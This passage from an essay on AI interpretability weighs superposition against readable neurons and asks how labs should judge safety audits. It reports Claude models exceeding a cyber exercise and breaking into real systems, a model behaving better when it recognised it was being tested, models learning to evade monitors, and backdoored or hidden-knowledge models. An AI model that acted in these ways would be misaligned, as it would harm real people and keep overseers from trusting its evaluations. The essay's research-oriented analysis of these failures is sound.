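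inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves something out. The Qwen model has a *shared expert* that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included those neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% when the team ranked them all together. This weakens the claim only a little, because 12% is still a small share.

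A second problem applies to mixture-of-experts models in general. The router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons, which can make the neurons look selective. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method that ignores the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The team had not yet run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

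These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, because a model can use a large number of readable neurons. Arora and colleagues also suggest that newer designs are making MLPs sparser. It is reasonable to hope that this will reduce the share of neurons that are active, but the number may not fall as models grow.

Another objection concerns which texts researchers use. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability largely because models may behave in unexpected and harmful ways in unfamiliar situations. A neuron may have one clear function on ordinary text and another on prompts that nobody has tried. The texts that agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues only partly address this objection, because they were meant to confirm the descriptions. It would also help to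 search for texts that activate a neuron strongly but don't fit its description.

### What would settle the dispute

Training the same network several times from different random starting points could distinguish between the two accounts. The combinations should change between runs if networks combine unrelated things arbitrarily, whereas similar combinations should keep appearing if neurons branch out from what they already detect.

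The accounts also predict different mistakes. In the toy model's pentagon, two features active together can look exactly like a third, inactive feature. If a language model uses superposition, certain pairs of unrelated concepts should sometimes make it behave as though an unrelated third were present. Under recursive generalization, it should mainly confuse things that have some connection, such as Colorado and tornadoes.

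The case for superposition would be much stronger if researchers found a second circuit like the supposed car circuit and showed that later neurons in it recover the hidden feature.

Both sides could also be right about different parts of the model, since readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model, but not in its neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

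Arithmetic supports her view of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. If even a tenth of the neurons each contributed a different feature, the stream would have to carry about 11 features per dimension. The toy model also fits her view, because its compressed list is a plain sum of feature directions, like the residual stream, whereas an MLP applies a further rule to each neuron's total.

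Linsefors's position seems the most plausible at present. The November studies give good evidence about neurons, but they don't show that the residual stream has enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

### Which findings would survive

Even if superposition turns out not to describe the neurons of language models, the mathematics of the toy model would still be correct, because Elhage and colleagues chose its features themselves. Only the claim that language models resemble the toy model would be false.

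Findings that rest on labelled examples and interventions would also mostly remain valid. Researchers found directions for emotions and harmful intent by comparing activations on different texts, without assuming anything about how many features a layer holds. A sum of readable neurons' output vectors is also a direction, so a probe can work whether or not neurons are readable.

Some discoveries made with learned features have passed a stricter test, because other researchers reached them without the doubtful assumption. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first used such features to find the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one of Anthropic's own models. Arora and colleagues then found matching groups of neurons in a different model without a learned dictionary. This is like deriving Fresnel's drag coefficient from telescope observations instead of from the ether. Interventions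 support the finding of a planned rhyme with "rabbit", but it would be worth tracing through neurons too.

Researchers would have to redo most of the work behind the conclusion that neurons were unreadable. That includes the 1.7% estimate from 2023 and an Anthropic study of a small model from the same year, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Better tools might change those scores even on the same models. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparisons in which autoencoder features beat neurons, using the neurons' own activations as the baseline.

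Dictionaries trained on neuron activations would lose their main justification, that of separating features the neurons had mixed together. 高 reports that Cammarata measured autoencoder features responding to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons do. If that holds generally, some of these dictionaries have made the network harder to read. Dictionaries trained on the residual stream would keep their justification if Linsefors is right, but their poor results against the baselines in earlier tests would still stand.

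Estimates of how many features a model has would be the least secure, because researchers chose the size of each dictionary on the assumption that there were many more features than neurons. Researchers could not simply count neurons instead, because several neurons may share one function, and Cammarata's percentages change with what he counts as one thing.

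## How laboratories should weigh safety conclusions from interpretability

Safety teams use interpretability without waiting for researchers to settle what neurons and features are. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete understanding of networks, which would mean breaking a model into readable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

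One reason for the change is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Safety teams often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, according to the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read a model's activations directly.

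Another reason is that models have misbehaved and someone has to explain why. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

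### The tools in use

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, despite their poor results against simpler methods, and described how in June 2026. Researchers find a transcript in which a model does something worrying, look for important features that were active, and may then watch for the same features in other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern only grammar or exact wording. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the team isolated groups of relevant features by comparing contrasting prompts.

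An experimental version averages the activations over a whole reply before looking for features. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the right answer is 88). For this reply, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77% of the time. But it picked the right reply out of ten only 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones.

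Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons contribute, but it also works on other activations. It is based on a table called a *Jacobian*, which records how much each later number in the model changes when an earlier one changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, then applies the average to a new activation to show which words that activation makes more likely.

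Suppose an activation has only two entries, 2 and 1. If the average slopes for the word "John" are 0.6 and −0.1, "John" scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. If the slopes for "Mary" are 0.1 and 0.3, "Mary" scores 0.5, and the lens ranks "John" higher.

A few bad positions can ruin the average. If the 0.6 came from slopes of 0.5 and 0.7 at two positions, a third position with a slope of −9 would change the average to −2.6 and John's score to −5.3. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy slopes. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and learns to ignore most of the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

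Both lenses amount to a single linear map for each layer, so they treat a given direction as favouring the same words in every context. They therefore depend on a form of the linear representation hypothesis, but they do not assume superposition and could still work if it turned out to be false.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change of direction a year before Anthropic announced its own. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks a measurable task connected to a safety goal, tries the simplest methods first, and designs new ones only when those fail. The team regrets that in 2024 it judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features. Nobody knew how a smaller error related to what an autoencoder could do.

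Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sees no realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough for interpretability to provide guarantees. He said this in a July 2025 podcast, extracts of which appear in the forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summed up the alternative as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other techniques. If the misses were random, interpretability alone would catch a given dangerous thought about 81% of the time (90% of 90%). But the misses may not be random, because dangerous concepts could be among the hardest to read.

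### What different claims require

Laboratories draw at least four kinds of safety claim from this work. The table shows what has to be true for each to hold.

| Claim | What must be true | Must the method be complete? |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention changed the model's behaviour | Unrelated interventions of the same size do not have the same effect | No |
| A detector works on labelled cases | The labels are right, and the cases it will meet in use resemble them | No |
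| A representation explains an action | The representation means what researchers think, and the action depends on it | No |
| Nothing dangerous was found, so the model is probably safe | The method would have found the danger if it were there | Yes |

A method is complete in this sense if it can detect every fault of the kind that matters. The other three claims are about something researchers found, so they can be true even if the method misses most of what a model represents.

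### An intervention changed behaviour

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), and the rate rose to about 8%.

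The claim that subtracting this direction raised the rate depends on very little theory. It would still be true if superposition were false, or even if the team had mislabeled the direction. It was enough to show that nobody should take the 0% at face value. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

Claiming that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time if it thought nobody was testing it requires more evidence. A large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt it and make it behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests. So the 8% supports the claim only if subtracting unrelated directions of the same length leaves the rate near zero. The original subtraction also removed only part of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and without any suspicion it might misbehave more often.

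### A detector works on labelled cases

Researchers can use a model's own neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open models using the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words the J-lens links to their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

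This is a good way to report a detector, because the comparisons show both what it adds and how much performance is lost by not using labels. The result does not require each neuron to have a single meaning, because if a neuron for weapons also responds to fireworks, the extra false alarms are counted in its score.

The result does require test cases that resemble those the detector will be used on. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and may not find the variables a model uses. For example, if most harmful requests in a test are rude, a detector could score well by responding to rudeness and then miss a polite request for the same thing. A high score on labelled cases cannot rule this out, so the test should include polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones.

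### A representation explains an action

Shone and Dunlap also studied *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, a model correctly answers fewer questions about hacking, but this may be because it has lost the facts or because it has only stopped giving them. They compared neurons before and after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. Some of these methods seem to work much like a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input switches on.

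Other researchers could check whether a method only hid a network's knowledge, even if they disagree about what any neuron means. If switching off the neurons that hide it brings back the right answers, the knowledge was still there, so one good experiment can be enough to show that it was hidden. It is much harder to show that a method removed the knowledge, because even if the answers do not come back, the knowledge might still be hidden in a way that nobody has thought of.

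Explaining why a model did something harmful is also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the open internet. How worrying a model's behaviour was depends heavily on whether it believed the instructions.

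Suppose researchers found a direction for "this is a simulation" and saw that it was active during a break-in. The model might have represented the simulation only because the instructions mentioned it. To show that the belief mattered, they would need to suppress the direction, run the same situation again and see whether the model still broke in. They would also need to suppress unrelated directions as a control, and check that the direction responds to belief in a simulation and not just to the word. Even then, they would have found one cause among several, which would be useful but would not rule out a worse motive.

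### Nothing dangerous was found

The same investigation shows how a search can miss something because it leaves out some of the data. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which Claude also had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident.

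Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the known incidents again was a sensible check, but four cases are too few to show that a search is reliable. A search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴ = 0.41). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

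This search did not require anyone to interpret activations, but when the evidence comes from inside the model, we also have to ask whether the method could have detected the danger in the activations it examined. A dictionary may have no feature for deception because the model does not deceive, because the dictionary is too small, or because the model does not represent deception as a direction.

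Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a broad claim of this kind: that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model generally, whereas context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations. Anthropic gives four grounds for the claim:

1. Experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
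2. Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes makes it somewhat unlikely.
3. The particular way it trained these models makes it somewhat unlikely.
4. Its alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Anthropic therefore does not base its conclusion on interpretability alone, or even on the alignment assessment alone. Four moderately good reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they do not share a weakness, and the first and last may well share one. If Anthropic's methods cannot detect some kind of misalignment, earlier models could have had it too, and Anthropic's experience with them would look just as reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

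METR has twice questioned how much Anthropic's assessments could detect. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being evaluated might have reduced. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

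By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report. METR published its review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also said their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

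METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

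Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, and this argument does not depend on superposition, linear features or any other theory of what happens inside a network. But the argument weakens as models improve. A laboratory that relies on it now will need better evidence about misalignment later, when a missed fault could also do more harm.

### How much a clean audit is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how doubt about a framework carries over to a safety conclusion. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. An audit catches 90% of such faults if its framework is adequate and 20% if it is not, and it never raises a false alarm. The auditors think their framework has a 60% chance of being adequate.

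If there is a fault, the chance that the audit misses it is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

A clean result can come from a missed fault or from a model without one. The chance that a fault remains is therefore

(0.1 × 0.38) / (0.1 × 0.38 + 0.9) = 0.041,

or 4.1%. Auditors who took their framework for granted would use a miss rate of 0.1 instead of 0.38 and get 1.1%. They would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly four.

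It helps less than one might expect to repeat the audit with the same framework. If the framework is inadequate, both audits suffer from it, and the chance that both miss a fault is

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.262.

Two clean results then leave a 2.8% chance of a fault. If the second audit used a different framework that was just as likely to be adequate, and the two audits failed independently, the chance that both miss a fault would be 0.38², or 0.144, and two clean results would leave a 1.6% chance of a fault.

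The table repeats the calculation for different degrees of confidence in the framework.

| Chance that the framework is adequate | Chance of a fault after one clean audit | After two clean audits in the same framework | After two that fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

Even the 2.8% is optimistic, because it assumes that an inadequate framework has a fresh 20% chance of catching the fault in each audit. Such a framework might instead detect 20% of possible faults and always miss the rest. If so, the figure is 3.5% after two clean audits, and further audits can never bring it below 3.4%.

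In this example, a clean result also gives auditors less reason to trust their framework. The chance that the framework is adequate falls from 60% to 58%, because a poor framework produces clean results more often than a good one does.

Auditors can learn much more by testing their framework on models with planted faults. Suppose colleagues train five models to have different hidden faults, and the auditors find all five. Auditors with a good framework would do this 59% of the time, and those with a poor one about 0.03% of the time, so the auditors could be almost certain that theirs is good. If they then found no fault in the real model, the chance that it had a hidden one would be about 1.1%.

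Shone and Dunlap ran tests of this general kind, comparing each neuron in a specially trained model with the same neuron in the original model. They found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Some of the models had backdoors. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it.

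This is better evidence that neurons are useful for auditing than a high score for their descriptions would be. But the auditor could compare the model with the original, and that may not help if the fault was there from the start. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because somebody created them quickly and on purpose. The auditors in the illustration can be nearly certain about faults like the five they found, and should be less certain about others.

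### Does the caloric comparison hold?

Olah's comparison between linear features and caloric partly holds even in safety work. An engineer in 1824 who believed Carnot's theorem would have been right not to expect a higher theoretical limit from replacing steam with air, although the proof relied on a false assumption. Similarly, the idea that models represent concepts as directions led researchers to steer Sonnet 4.5, which showed that a test was misleading. That experiment will remain useful even if a better theory replaces the idea behind it.

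One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to the shift to practical results. The critic argued that the most important breakthroughs come from curiosity, and that asking for a useful result within ten years would steer researchers away from them. As an example, the critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Carnot did have a practical question in mind, but nobody in 1824 could have foreseen that his comparison of heat to falling water would lead to the concept of entropy. This is a good argument for letting some researchers pursue a doubtful framework for a long time, but it does not make the framework's conclusions any safer to rely on in the meantime.

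Language models are also harder to test to failure than engines were. A boiler that is too weak for its pressure bursts, whatever its builder believes about heat, and the builder can make the next one stronger. Laboratories can make models fail too, but the failures they fear most may be rare or may require circumstances that nobody can safely create. When a test does produce such a failure, it may also harm real people, as the cybersecurity incidents showed.

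The other difference is that heat did not change in response to being measured, whereas Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. Training can make this worse. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, it may learn to behave well or to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. The monitor stops going off in both cases, so the developers cannot tell from the monitor alone which has happened.

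Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the physicists because they can build networks with known faults, run the same model repeatedly from the same starting point, and switch off any neuron. This makes a method's failures easier to find, if researchers look for them.

On balance, the historical comparison gives good support for using superposition and linear features to decide which experiments to run, but little for releasing a model because a method based on them found no problems. Carnot's theorem was a positive result that other people could test, whereas a clean audit is a negative result from a method that may miss some kinds of problem.

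### Rules for using the evidence

Scientists could have used four tests to judge a result before they knew the true theory: a second derivation, a new kind of prediction, a comparison with a baseline, and a calculation of where the result would fail. Laboratories can turn these tests into rules for their reports.

Laboratories should name the assumption behind each conclusion, as James Thomson did when he noted that he was relying on the conservation of heat. A laboratory that reports finding no sign of deception with a sparse autoencoder should add that this assumes the model represents deception along directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. Readers who doubt this could then discount the conclusion, and see that some other results, such as the effect of subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5, do not depend on the assumption.

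Each result also needs a baseline that suits the claim. For steering, the baseline is an unrelated direction of the same length, and for a detector, it is the simplest method that does the same job. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour predicts that behaviour better than just reading the prompt. For a clean audit, the most useful figure is how many planted faults the auditors caught with the method, compared with how many they caught without it.

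When a conclusion matters a lot, a laboratory should look for support from a method that does not rely on the same assumption. Two dictionaries of different sizes share almost all their assumptions. A probe and the J-lens both depend on linear directions, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between unrelated methods. Behavioural tests do not rely on any assumption about directions, but they can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested. They complement a probe well because the two methods are likely to fail for different reasons.

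Experience after release can help too. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 in March because the public had already been using it for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence comes too late to inform the release decision and reveals little about rare situations, but it does not depend on any theory of neurons.

Laboratories should also state which models, layers and kinds of text they tested. testingthewaters lists kinds of text that would show whether a finding about neurons holds more widely, including gibberish, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strings known to make models behave strangely, and malicious prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. If a laboratory has checked a deception probe only on ordinary English conversations, it should not use the probe's failure to detect deception as evidence about a model that is writing code by itself for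 hours. The laboratory could say how far it expects the result to extend and why, but it should present this as a guess.

Finally, a laboratory should re-examine its conclusions when an assumption behind them is rejected. This is practical only if it has recorded which conclusions depend on which assumptions. If researchers came to agree with Cammarata about superposition, for example, a laboratory could keep most of its steering results and detectors. But it would need to re-examine any audit that found no problems and that used a dictionary because the auditors thought neurons were unreadable. It would start with audits of the most capable models still in use.

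Some of those conclusions would probably survive, as Carnot's theorem did, but the theorem needed a new proof. Until someone finds a new justification for a safety conclusion, the laboratory should return to its risk estimate from before the audit, which was 10% in the illustration.
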